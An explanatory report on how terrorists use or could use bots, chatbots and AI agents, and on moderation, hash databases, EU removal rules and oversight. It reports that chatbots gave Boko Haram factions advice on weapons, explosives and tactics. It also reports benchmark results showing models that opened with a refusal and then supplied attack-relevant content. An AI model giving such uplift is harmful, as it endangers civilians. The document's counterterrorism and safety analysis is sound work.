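# Terrorist misuse of automated agents, and the case for moderation and human oversight

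## What automated agents are and how they can be misused or overseen

Automated agents are computer programs that post messages, hold conversations, search, write code or operate websites with little or no human direction at each step. Businesses use them to answer customers and process orders, and individuals use them to sort mail or book travel. Terrorists and other malicious people can use the same programs to spread propaganda, approach recruits, research a target or break into a computer network. Companies and governments try to prevent this through moderation, which means finding content or accounts that break rules and removing, restricting or reporting them. They also rely on human oversight, which lets a person monitor an automated system and stop, correct or approve what it does.

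Terrorists certainly use artificial intelligence. Whether they use automated agents is a narrower question, and the answer depends on what the word "agent" covers.

### One task, three kinds of program

Suppose a residents' association wants thirty neighbours to come to a meeting about a playground.

The organiser could use a bot, a program that acts through an online account or service without a person directing each action. The simplest bots follow a script. The organiser picks the date, writes the invitation, enters thirty addresses and sets the bot to send the invitation on Monday and a reminder on Thursday to anyone who has not clicked "yes". If a neighbour writes back to ask whether the hall has a ramp, the bot has no rule for answering, so the organiser has to reply.

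A chatbot converses with a user and, on its own, takes no action outside the conversation. If someone organising an event in a hall asks for an invitation, the chatbot will write a decent one, along with a Polish translation and a shorter version for the noticeboard. It will also draft a reply to a question about the hall's ramp if the organiser pastes the question in. But the organiser still has to copy and send the messages, and take care of the date, the addresses and the hall.

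An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of AI that generates text) that plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, code or messaging. The organiser types "get as many neighbours as possible to a playground meeting next week" and gives the agent access to the association's mailbox and calendar. The agent looks up when the hall is free, finds addresses in old correspondence, writes and sends the invitations, reads the replies, moves the meeting when six people cannot make Tuesday, and answers the question about the ramp. The organiser only has to set the goal and grant access. Anything more, such as checking the messages before they go out, is optional. Without that check, the agent may invite a man who left the association after a lawsuit, and the organiser may not find out until later.

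*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and set four conditions for counting one as an agent. An agent must make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user. It must pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without a prompt for each use. It must be able to change things outside the conversation, and it must handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. Agents still vary in autonomy, and the index borrows a scale that runs from a user who directs the work, through one who shares or approves it, to one who only watches.

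The categories partly overlap. An AI agent that posts through a social media account is also a bot, and 12 of the 30 products in the index are chat applications with tools attached, so the same product can be a chatbot one minute and an agent the next. The useful test is whether the system acts outside the conversation. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often do harm through a person who acts on the output, whereas an agent can do harm directly, for instance by hacking a website. A chatbot leaves a malicious user the same chores it leaves the playground organiser, and during each one the user may lose interest, make a mistake or attract attention. An agent removes many of those chances by doing the chores itself.

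Any such system involves three parties. The operator is the person or group that gives the agent its task and runs it (the association, in the example). The provider is the company that supplies the agent's AI model. The platform is the service on which a bot interacts with people, such as a social network, a messaging app or, in the neighbours' case, email.

### The stages of misuse, and how rare it is

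*Next-Generation Terrorism* (d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to show where agents fit into terrorist activity. It comes from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, and sorts cases by the stages of "malevolent innovation": generating ideas, planning attacks and executing them. Hunter uses this term in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity* for terrorists' adoption of new methods of violence.

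An agent's contribution varies by stage. Someone who is still forming ideas needs only conversation, which a chatbot can supply. Planning involves searching, comparing and keeping track of what remains to be done, and an agent can save significant time on these tasks. The distinction between chatbots and agents matters most in execution, because only a system that acts outside the conversation can take part. An agent might carry out most of a digital attack, such as a network intrusion, but physical violence still requires a person or a machine at the scene.

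D'Amato and colleagues also distinguish types of agent, including reflex, goal-based and learning systems. In the usual textbook sense, a reflex system responds to a trigger by a fixed rule, as the scripted bot does; a goal-based system chooses steps to reach a set goal; and a learning system changes its behaviour with experience. Their category is therefore wider than the language-model agents that most people now have in mind. Even with this wider category, they conclude that the current rate of terrorist use is low. They forecast future use because terrorists have adopted new technology before.

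Terrorists' frequent use of AI is compatible with their rare use of agents. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), the UN Secretary-General reported in July 2026 that AI had become a recurring feature of terrorist activity, and that investigations had uncovered its use to select targets, conduct counter-surveillance and evade law enforcement. But "AI" here includes chatbots, translation software and image generators. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who reviewed the research in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy, distinguishes documented misuse from predicted misuse and finds that work on documented misuse deals largely with propaganda. When AI is used closer to an attack, it tends to be a chatbot. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), cite a charge sheet from India's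 National Investigation Agency about a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, which reportedly alleges that the main accused consulted YouTube and ChatGPT about making a device. On that account, the software supplied information and people did everything else.

Byman and Subrahmanian argue that such misuse is rare because terrorist groups are conservative about technology. A weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it exposes members to surveillance. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and groups tend to adopt new tools only once these are commercially available, widely used, or proven by states and private industry. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI's effects to be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

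The argument is good for exotic weapons but weaker for agents, which are quickly becoming easier to try. Every product in the index by Staufer and colleagues had to work off the shelf, without software engineering skills, and an extremist who already pays for a chatbot may get an agent with the next update. Researchers can also only count the cases that someone has discovered, and most of the agents in the index do not, by default, tell the people they deal with that they are AI. "Low" is therefore a fair description of the known cases but a less certain one of actual misuse, although the terrorists' own caution gives some reason to think the two are close.

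### Where someone can step in

There are three places where someone can intervene: at the provider, on the platform, and in the operator's own supervision of the agent.

The provider sees the instructions. It can train its model to refuse harmful requests, watch for patterns of misuse and close an account. Its position is strong because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). But a malicious user doesn't have to go to any of those companies. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026, according to the CSIS brief, and anyone could download them. Once a model runs on the operator's own computer, its maker no longer sees what the operator asks of it.

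A platform has records of which account sent a message, how many messages it sent and who complained, but it normally has no access to the instructions behind the messages. For the first few messages, an agent told to befriend lonely teenagers may look much like one told to get people to a meeting about a playground. Platform moderation therefore has to rely on behaviour and content, and it has to work whatever model the operator has chosen.

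The operator can supervise the agent by approving each message before it goes out or by stopping a task halfway. This protects other people from the mistakes of a well-meaning operator's agent. If the operator is a terrorist, however, close supervision makes the agent more dangerous, because the operator will catch its mistakes. Much public discussion of "keeping a human in the loop" overlooks that this is a safeguard only if the human wants to prevent harm. Oversight of a malicious operator therefore has to come from the provider or the platform.

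NCITE has begun to test how malicious operators would work with their agents. In *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity*, d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people give harmful planning tasks to an autonomous system that then goes against or beyond their intentions. Users' trust in the system and their willingness to act on its output depended heavily on whether it had behaved as they expected. Their desire to carry out a plan shifted with the system's output, while trust rested more on their existing attitudes. If erratic behaviour does deter such users, the unreliability of agents has provided a little accidental protection, which will disappear as products improve.

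Police and security agencies act from outside, by investigating and arresting the operator. Kenneth Yeo Yaoren, in RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit The Future of Extremist Radicalisation Online* (2026), therefore addresses his proposals to security agencies as well as to providers and platforms. But the agencies depend a good deal on private companies, which hold much of the relevant infrastructure and expertise.

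All of these people need a way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones, and every method makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item or person that a detector flags as harmful, as when a spam filter blocks an account for sending thirty identical playground invitations in a minute. A false negative is a harmful item or person that the detector misses. The number of each kind of error depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Terrorists are a tiny fraction of any platform's users, so even an accurate detector can flag many more innocent people than guilty ones.

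Byman and Subrahmanian raise this problem about counterterrorism software in general. They argue that terrorism is statistically rare and hard to predict from behaviour, and that a high score does not mean a person will commit violence. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency of officials to defer to a computer's output even when the evidence behind it is weak. Human review does not reduce false positives if the reviewer approves everything the detector flags.

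### Who counts as a terrorist

*Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) defines terrorism as the unlawful use or threat of violence, outside regular warfare and typically against civilians, to pursue political, ideological, religious or other objectives. Terrorists aim to create fear and send a message to people beyond the immediate victims. Violent extremism is a broader term for ideologies and actions that justify or promote violence for such ends.

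Several of the best-documented cases of automated misuse fall outside this definition because a state was behind the agent, the attacker acted alone and had no clear cause, or nobody has established who the operator was. They are still worth studying, mainly because techniques spread. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that cybercriminals are behind the most sophisticated and scalable harms that involve AI, and that the boundary between them and extremists is eroding. If terrorists copy proven techniques, these cases are the best available guide to what the technology could do for them and where safeguards might hold or fail, though they cannot show that any terrorist group has the skill or the wish to do the same.

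It can be hard to tell who is behind a bot campaign. After the murders in Southport, England, in July 2024, a new TikTok account began posting AI-generated protest posters, which quickly drew 57,000 views. James Stevenson, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism linked the spread to coordinated networks of bots. An extremist group, a foreign state or a few people with a grudge could have run the bots, and view counts are not enough to tell which.

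### Drones and other machines

Most automated agents are software and affect the physical world only through people. Drones are the main exception, and the term covers both remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons. A person steers a remotely piloted drone from a distance and picks its target. An autonomous weapon, by the definition Cook and colleagues use, searches for, selects and engages targets without human intervention. In a common hybrid of the two, a person plans the strike and AI guides the last part of the flight.

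Terrorists have piloted drones. At least 65 violent non-state groups were able to deploy drones by 2023, according to Cook and colleagues. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) describes growing efforts by lone attackers and small cells to use commercial models. Most of the lone attackers' plots have failed. In October 2025, Belgian authorities uncovered one against Prime Minister Bart De Wever and other politicians that would have used a drone to carry the payload.

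There appears to be no documented terrorist attack with a drone that selected its own target. Cook and colleagues called the possibility speculative in October 2024, and the cases reported since then involve states at war. Ukraine has carried out what Small Wars Journal (2026) describes as a one-off test, though Ukrainian rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. The drone had selected the target itself, according to OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026). Experts believe these were the first deaths that Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), which cites New York Times reporting. The drone used a small Nvidia computer that resellers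 sell in Russia, although Nvidia does not. This suggests that a terrorist group would find the hardware easier to get than the skill to use it.

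## Islamic State's automated accounts and the rules for removing terrorist content

Supporters of Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, were using bots years before language models became widely available. The bots spread propaganda on Twitter (now X) and later ran discussion groups on the messaging app Telegram. The response to the group's online campaign led to much of today's system for removing terrorist content, including a shared database of known files and an EU law that gives companies one hour to obey a removal order. Both deal with content that someone has already identified, so they are less useful against a program that keeps producing new content.

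### Automated posting on Twitter

Islamic State's most successful tool on Twitter was an app called the Dawn of Glad Tidings. Thousands of supporters signed up to it in 2014, letting it post through their accounts while they kept tweeting as usual. The app could then post the same message from thousands of accounts at once. On the day Islamic State took the Iraqi city of Mosul, it posted 40,000 synchronised tweets this way, according to *Automating Terror* (Alrhmoun, Winter and Kertész, 2023). Twitter shut the app down in June 2014, which silenced thousands of accounts overnight.

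Supporters then built many small clusters of bots, each posting through a different service, so that losing one cluster would not stop the others. Some of these services were popular automation tools with harmless everyday uses, and Twitter was unlikely to block them. The technology was ordinary, which fits Byman and Subrahmanian's view that terrorists prefer tools others have already proven.

In *The ISIS Twitter Census*, Berger and Morgan (2015) tried to measure the whole network. They started from 454 known supporters, collected data on the roughly 47,000 accounts those supporters followed, ranked the accounts by how likely they were to belong to supporters, and checked samples by hand. Also using partial data on another 1.9 million accounts, they estimated that supporters used at least 46,000 accounts between 4 October and 27 November 2014. They gave a maximum of about 70,000 in one place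 and 90,000 in another, but thought the true number was closer to the minimum. The estimate excludes bots, and it counts accounts rather than supporters, some of whom ran more than one.

Automation was common among these accounts. Berger and Morgan detected 6,216 accounts that used bots or spam techniques for at least some tweets, and excluded the 3,301 that posted little else from their main sample. Even in the remaining sample of 20,000 accounts, perhaps 20 percent or more of the tweets came from bots or apps. This share doesn't measure automated propaganda, because the busiest apps posted prayers and verses from the Quran, and many people with no connection to Islamic State used them. People also remained central to the campaign. Much of its success came from 500 to 2,000 hyperactive accounts that tweeted in concentrated bursts.

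Twitter began suspending large numbers of supporters' accounts in September 2014. By January 2015 it had suspended only 678 of the 20,000 accounts in the main sample (3.4 percent), but those had averaged 46.6 tweets a day, against 14.5 for the accounts that remained, and other users had retweeted them about nine times as often. Retweets among the remaining accounts fell by almost 19 percent. Supporters also spent much more effort advertising replacement accounts, which left less for propaganda and recruitment. Berger and Morgan thought the minimum size of the network might have fallen to 30,000 accounts by early 2015, but they warned that their before and after samples were not fully comparable and that the suspensions had begun before they started collecting data.

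They also worried about side effects. Suspensions made the network harder to join, but people who did join heard fewer outside voices, which could speed up radicalisation. Intelligence agencies could also lose a source of information. For these reasons, they advised against targeting the accounts that held the network together, even though this would have done the most damage to it.

Suspensions seem to have kept the network small. A follow-up study, *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, found fewer than 3,000 English-language accounts active at any one time. Supporters typically had 300 to 400 followers each, and waves of suspensions periodically pushed the number down.

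### Telegram and the removals of 2019

As Twitter became harder for it to use, Islamic State moved its main operation to Telegram. The app offers channels, where only administrators can post, and groups, where any member can. It also lets anyone build a bot, which can publish files, delete messages or admit new members at any hour.

Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated action days against jihadist networks on Telegram in October 2018 and November 2019. Its staff referred suspected propaganda to the companies hosting it, which decided whether to remove it. In the 2019 operation, 12 EU countries and nine online services took part, and Europol referred more than 26,000 items, according to Eurojust's *EU judicial and law enforcement authorities join forces to disrupt terrorist propaganda* (2019). Telegram said it took down 2,096 "terrorist accounts and bots" on 22 November and 2,959 the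 next day, compared with the usual 200 to 300, according to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*. Telegram did not say how many of these were bots.

A high number of removals is weak evidence that removal works, since supporters can open new accounts. CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* gives better evidence, drawn from 7.8 million posts in 1,911 jihadist channels and groups on Telegram. The 2018 operation had only a modest effect on activity. After the 2019 operation, activity dropped sharply and stayed low. Jihadists created 105 new channels, compared with 12 after the 2018 operation, but these lasted an average of 14 days instead of 302. CREST attributes the difference to sustained pressure and to offline police work alongside the removals. Some jihadists also tried other platforms, including Rocket.Chat, TamTam and Hoop Messenger.

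The network partly recovered. An Islamic State video from early November 2019 had 37,000 views on Telegram, and one from January 2020 had more than 21,000, according to GNET (2020), the research arm of an industry body that works against terrorist content. Two videos are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the group had lost much of its audience, but not all.

The most detailed evidence about the bots dates from after these removals. Between February and September 2021, Alrhmoun and colleagues collected messages from 3,940 public groups and channels that supported Islamic State. They identified 106 bots, which had posted 39,211 messages, mostly in Arabic but also in English, Urdu, Farsi and other languages. Volunteers who called themselves "bot creators" built most of the bots and advertised their services to other supporters.

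The researchers then mapped which bots were active in which groups, and found two main clusters. Most of the bots in the first distributed propaganda. The second cluster, which accounted for more than three quarters of all the messages, consisted mainly of administrative bots that blocked spammers, deleted messages and let people in. Islamic State's supporters were thus using bots for moderation. This reduced volunteers' work and kept the groups usable, but it probably did less to reach new people than one might expect of bots.

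All the bots that Alrhmoun and colleagues found ran simple scripts rather than language models, so they could not hold the kind of conversation a recruiter needs. The median bot lasted about a day and the longest-lived lasted 213 days. One Urdu-language bot disappeared and came back half a dozen times under slightly different names. Telegram's removals therefore disrupted individual bots much more than the network.

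In 2019, removal worked best when it forced people to spend time rebuilding. AI agents could weaken this effect if they could open new accounts and find the old audience without human help. There appears to be no documented case of Islamic State using an agent this way, but rebuilding is the kind of repetitive task with a clear goal that people use agents for.

### How hash matching works

The same propaganda video may appear on dozens of platforms, and it would be wasteful for moderators on each to find it separately. They can share the work through hash matching, which recognises known banned files by comparing short digital fingerprints, or hashes, computed from the files.

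If a moderator at a video site finds an Islamic State execution video, the site's software can use a formula to turn the file into a hash, a long number from which nobody can reconstruct the video. The site can then add the hash to a shared database, with labels for the type of content and the group that made it. When someone uploads a file to another platform, that platform's software can compute the file's hash with the same formula and look it up in the database. If it finds a match, the platform knows that another company has identified the file as terrorist content, without having received the original video or any information about the person who first posted it.

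A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different number. A perceptual hash describes what an image or video looks like, so similar pictures get similar numbers. The software counts how many digits differ between two perceptual hashes and reports a match if the count is below a threshold. This catches copies that someone has resized or compressed. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but produces more false positives.

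The main shared database for terrorist content belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2017. Only member companies can add hashes or search them. At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes, according to GIFCT (2025). These represented about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and about 200 texts from PDF files. The total number of hashes fell slightly over the year because members removed entries they no longer needed, but the number of distinct items rose by 38,000.

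The files must meet shared criteria. At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list, chiefly al-Qaeda and Islamic State. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, GIFCT admitted footage attackers had filmed of their own violence. It later added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. Glorification of terrorist acts now makes up about three quarters of the entries labelled by behaviour, while recruitment and instruction account for 5 percent.

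When a file matches a hash in the database, each company decides under its own rules whether to remove it, send it to a human reviewer or leave it up. This discretion matters because the same footage might appear in a news report. But a company can also choose to delete every match automatically, which makes the quality of the database very important. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but by the end of 2024 they had done so for only about 2 percent of the hashes, and most of that feedback was positive. For the rest, a company that relies on the database is largely trusting the judgement of whichever member added the hash.

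Coverage is also uneven. Telegram, the platform Islamic State preferred, was not among the 24 services that GIFCT listed as connected or connecting to the database. Seven more companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Anthropic provides AI models, so membership is no longer limited to companies that host user content.

Hash matching would also have missed most of what Islamic State's Telegram bots did. About 94 percent of the messages that Alrhmoun and colleagues collected were plain text, and the database consists almost entirely of images and videos.

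### What changes when AI makes the content

A hash can only match something that a person or program has already found. This was a reasonable limitation when a group's media office released a few videos a week and its supporters copied them. With generative AI, a supporter can turn one message into hundreds of different posters, voice recordings and translations. Each new file has its own cryptographic hash, which isn't in the database.

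Perceptual hashing solves part of the problem, because it still matches a file that AI has only lightly edited. It does not help much when a new image conveys the same message as the old one but looks nothing like it. Loosening the matching threshold enough to catch such an image would also catch a great many innocent ones.

Terrorist content was difficult to list even before this. Tech Against Terrorism, which runs its own hash database, says that databases in this field are small compared with those for child sexual abuse material. One reason is that terrorist content varies a lot and identifying it depends on context, so somebody has to verify each item before adding it. The same execution video may be propaganda on one account and evidence on another.

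The proposed remedies do not depend on matching an exact file. GIFCT has extended its criteria to web addresses that lead to terrorist material, because these addresses can remain useful when the material itself changes. Companies also use classifiers, programs trained on examples to estimate whether new content breaks the rules. Classifiers can recognise new propaganda, but they need more human review than exact matching because they only estimate what content means, whereas an exact match establishes that two files are the same.

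Moderators can also look for automated behaviour. Berger and Morgan identified some of the Twitter bots by their large volumes of identical messages, and others by technical traces. AI-written posts need not be identical, so the first clue is becoming less useful, but timing and shared infrastructure may still reveal a network. The error rates of such detectors vary a great deal between platforms and methods.

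### The one-hour rule

Governments have made some of this work compulsory. The most important law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which has applied since June 2022. It was the first EU law to require hosting services to moderate illegal content, according to Albus in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, and it prepared the way for the broader Digital Services Act.

Under the regulation, an authority in any EU country can order a company to remove terrorist content. The company must delete the content, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. Before sending a company its first order, the authority must give it 12 hours' notice of the procedure and deadlines, except in an emergency. A company may take longer than an hour if it has a genuine technical or operational reason, which it must explain to the authority.

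Terrorist content includes material that incites or glorifies attacks, seeks members for a terrorist group or gives instructions for weapons. The definition excludes material for journalism, education, research or art, as well as radical opinions on political questions. The law covers services that make users' content available to the public, such as social networks and file-sharing sites, but not email or private messaging. A group that people must apply to join still counts as public if it admits them automatically. Some of the groups where Islamic State's bots controlled entry would therefore probably fall under the law, but a group whose administrator chose each member would not.

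The regulation also requires more from services that are "exposed" to terrorist content, a status that a national authority can impose after repeated orders. These services must take "specific measures" to protect themselves. They can choose the measures, which may include more staff, better ways for users to report content, or automated detection. There is no obligation to use automated tools, as eucrim's *Regulation Addressing the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Passed* points out. If a company does use them, it has to provide human oversight and verification so that the software does not remove lawful material, and show the authority that it has enough capacity to do so. (The EU's AI Act has its own rules on human oversight, which apply to certain AI systems rather than to hosted content.)

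An authority that orders a removal must state its reasons, and both the company and the user can challenge the order in court. They can also ask the authority in the country where the company is based to examine an order from abroad. If that authority finds a serious violation of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order loses its effect. Users can complain directly to a company about material it removed through its specific measures, and the company must restore the material if the complaint is justified. According to the European Union's *Removal Order* (2021), the standard form for these orders, the company must keep removed content for six months, or longer if an authority or court asks, so that it can be restored.

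Authorities have used the one-hour power sparingly. By the end of 2023, six countries had issued at least 349 orders, according to the European Commission (2024). Ireland, where several of the largest platforms have their European headquarters, issued its first order in 2025. It issued no others that year, and the company removed the content, according to the *TCOR Transparency Report 2025* from Ireland's police, the Garda Síochána. Platforms remove far more material under their own rules.

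### Journalism and evidence of war crimes

Critics of the regulation fear that tight deadlines and heavy penalties will lead companies to delete anything doubtful. A company that persistently ignores removal orders risks a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, but it usually faces little penalty for wrongly deleting a video. The cheapest way to avoid fines is to let software remove suspicious files before any authority complains. Software is particularly likely to misjudge footage of atrocities, because perpetrators, witnesses and reporters may all publish the same scenes.

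The best-known documented cases of such losses predate the regulation. In August 2017 the New York Times reported that YouTube had removed thousands of videos documenting atrocities in Syria after it introduced new software to find extremist content. YouTube restored some of them after the uploaders objected. That same month, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied partly on execution videos from social media. Software that detects violent propaganda might well have flagged those videos, since they did show executions.

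Human Rights Watch later checked the social media posts it had cited as evidence in its own reports. *Video Unavailable* (2020) reported that 11 percent had disappeared. The people who posted them may have deleted some, so automatic moderation did not necessarily cause every loss. But the figure excludes videos that software blocked before an investigator saw them, and nobody can count those.

Officials also make mistakes. In April 2019 the Internet Archive, a digital library, reported that a French police unit had wrongly flagged more than 550 of its web addresses, including those of scholarly articles, as terrorist propaganda. The requests were referrals, so the library could refuse them. A binding order with a one-hour deadline would have left its staff much less time to notice the error.

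In April 2024 the European Commission told members of the European Parliament who still had doubts that the regulation contains enough safeguards, according to Agence Europe's *Commission gives MEPs a positive initial assessment of the regulation*. The law explicitly protects journalism, requires human checks on automated tools and lets people appeal. There have also been few orders, so the one-hour deadline is unlikely to have directly caused mass deletion.

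Critics also worry about what companies remove voluntarily to avoid orders, which the number of orders does not measure. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), drew on interviews with 62 officials, company staff and outside experts. It found that the rules were difficult to interpret and that there was a risk of companies removing too much. It also found that moderation could fall more heavily on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often received less scrutiny. The interviews are good evidence of how the system works in practice, but they cannot establish how often it goes wrong.

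There is still no reliable EU-wide rate of wrongful removal. Companies must publish yearly figures on removals, complaints and reinstatements, and Kieran Maynard's *EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation* gathers those for 2022 to 2025 in one dataset. Maynard warns that the figures are not comparable because companies measure different things. Even if they were comparable, reinstatements would be a poor measure of error because they depend on someone complaining. A newsroom in Paris probably will complain, but a witness in Syria who has lost an account or been killed will not.

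EDRi (2024), a network of digital rights groups, noted that the Commission published its first reports on the regulation more than eight months late. The Commission has since promised to complete a full evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026). A useful test would be for independent reviewers to examine a random sample of what companies' software removed, including items nobody appealed.

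The loss of removed material would be easier to fix. Keeping it for six months is enough for most appeals but short for a war crimes investigation, which may start years after the event, and a court cannot ask a company to keep a video the court does not know exists. Human Rights Watch has proposed that platforms send such material to an independent archive, where investigators could request it. This would keep evidence available without leaving execution videos on public view. It would do little for a journalist whose report is removed on the day of an attack and who needs a person at the company to review the case quickly.

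## Boko Haram's use of AI assistants and the tests of whether AI systems refuse

Removal orders and hash databases deal with material that someone has shared. A conversation with a chatbot is private, so there is no post to take down. Prevention depends mainly on whether the model refuses and whether its provider reports the user to the police.

Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, say that they often got what they wanted from commercial chatbots. Several organisations have tested AI models with requests a terrorist might make, and found that many of the models helped. Getting an answer does not necessarily make an attack more effective, and researchers disagree about how much AI adds to what terrorists can already do.

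### What the former members described

Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The group's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to Islamic State's global network, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS).

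Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members of both factions in north-east Nigeria. Her study, published in July 2026, takes its title, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, from a former commander's remark. It draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. She says in a podcast, Byman, Bacon and Juelich's *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that they cover events from 2023 to about mid-2025.

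The interviewees said that the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for much of the practical work of an armed group. Before attacks, members asked about captured weapons, explosives, tactics, logistics and security. During operations they asked for tactical adjustments, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. Some questions, such as those about repairing vehicles, were harmless in themselves, but others were the kind that providers train their models to refuse.

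Boko Haram takes many of its weapons from soldiers and military bases, and its fighters do not always recognise what they have taken. They used to ask contacts in the wider jihadist network for help and wait for a reply, or for a trainer to visit. Juelich's interviewees said that commanders now asked a chatbot at the camp and got maintenance advice straight away.

Both factions set up teams of five to 20 people to question the chatbots, pass the answers to commanders and train others. Operatives linked to Islamic State gave ISWAP laptops, paid subscriptions and lessons, and 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters reportedly attended one session. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. The leaders rely heavily on coercion, do not trust their foot soldiers and also restrict their access to phones and the internet. As HSToday points out, a team with its own devices, budget and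 rules can retain a skill after any one member leaves.

In all of these cases, people consulted chatbots rather than using autonomous agents. One former member quoted by ADF Magazine described typing or speaking a question and getting a detailed answer. People then had to decide whether to believe the answer and had to act on it themselves. The members knew that chatbots make things up, and said they sometimes had to supplement the answers with their own thinking. Some people died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions, although Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the people had carried them out badly.

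The AI teams would be an obvious place for either faction to try AI agents, because they already have the subscriptions, devices and trained staff. Their main complaint was that they had too few people with technical expertise, so a product that needed less of it would suit them well. This is a reason to expect them to use agents, but it isn't evidence that they have.

### How far to trust the interviews

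Testimony like this is rare. Most research on terrorists and AI deals with propaganda, which anyone can collect online, and Juelich thinks this has led researchers to overlook uses that leave no public trace. Even after almost a decade of work on Boko Haram, she needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk about AI, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

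But the sample was only 27 people, all of whom had left the group. Juelich spoke to most of them more than once, which may have helped her spot contradictions but did not enlarge the sample. Former members may also have reasons to exaggerate the group's sophistication, or may misremember whether advice came from a chatbot or a trainer. Because access was restricted, an ordinary fighter who says that AI made a bomb more powerful could easily be repeating what a commander told him.

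The accounts are more believable because members of both factions described similar training and AI teams, even though the factions are rivals and got their training through different contacts. The interviewees also talked about refusals, suspended accounts, false answers and fatal accidents, which people who only wanted to impress a researcher would probably have left out.

The interviews are therefore good evidence that both factions used chatbots regularly and organised themselves to do so, but weaker evidence of what the chatbots wrote. The providers could check this against their own records if they could identify the group's accounts.

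AI companies responded that their safeguards had improved since the period Juelich studied. This is reasonable, because most of the use she describes dates from 2024 and her study did not test the latest safeguards. ASIS International calls the improvement debatable, partly because the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, found that the companies' safety commitments had mostly weakened since 2025. But a company can weaken its public commitments while its model gets better at refusing, so finding out whether models refuse requires testing them directly.

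### What the refusal tests measured

Tech Against Terrorism, which also runs one of the databases of terrorist content, did this on a large scale. Its benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, covered 27 models from different companies. DW reports that it used more than 2,300 prompts, while the organisation's own announcement, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), gives the number as almost 2,500. This is the total across all the models, or roughly 90 prompts for each.

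The prompts came from real terrorist uses of AI. Each was a single question in English, and the testers did not follow up or try again after a refusal. Around a third of the answers gave what Tech Against Terrorism calls "usable uplift", meaning help towards an attack beyond what someone could easily find with a web search. Answers that repeated an encyclopaedia article or were confidently wrong would not count. Tech Against Terrorism graded the answers itself, comparing them with equivalent web searches.

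The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a test that checked only the first sentence would have counted these as refusals. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons, which suggests that developers had concentrated on the most recognisable dangers.

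The models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The least safe were two open models whose safety training other people had removed, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Leaving out these two of the 27 models would lower the overall share of usable answers by about five percentage points at most, so their inclusion does not alone explain the result.

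The third is a share of answers, but *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis by ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, misreports it as a third of the models. It also isn't the probability that a terrorist will get help, because terrorists do not choose models or questions at random. Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as a minimum, since it tested only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list and used only single questions. The figures are plausibly a minimum for a persistent user, but the other 125 kinds of misuse could be easier or harder for models to recognise, so the average for the full list could be higher or lower.

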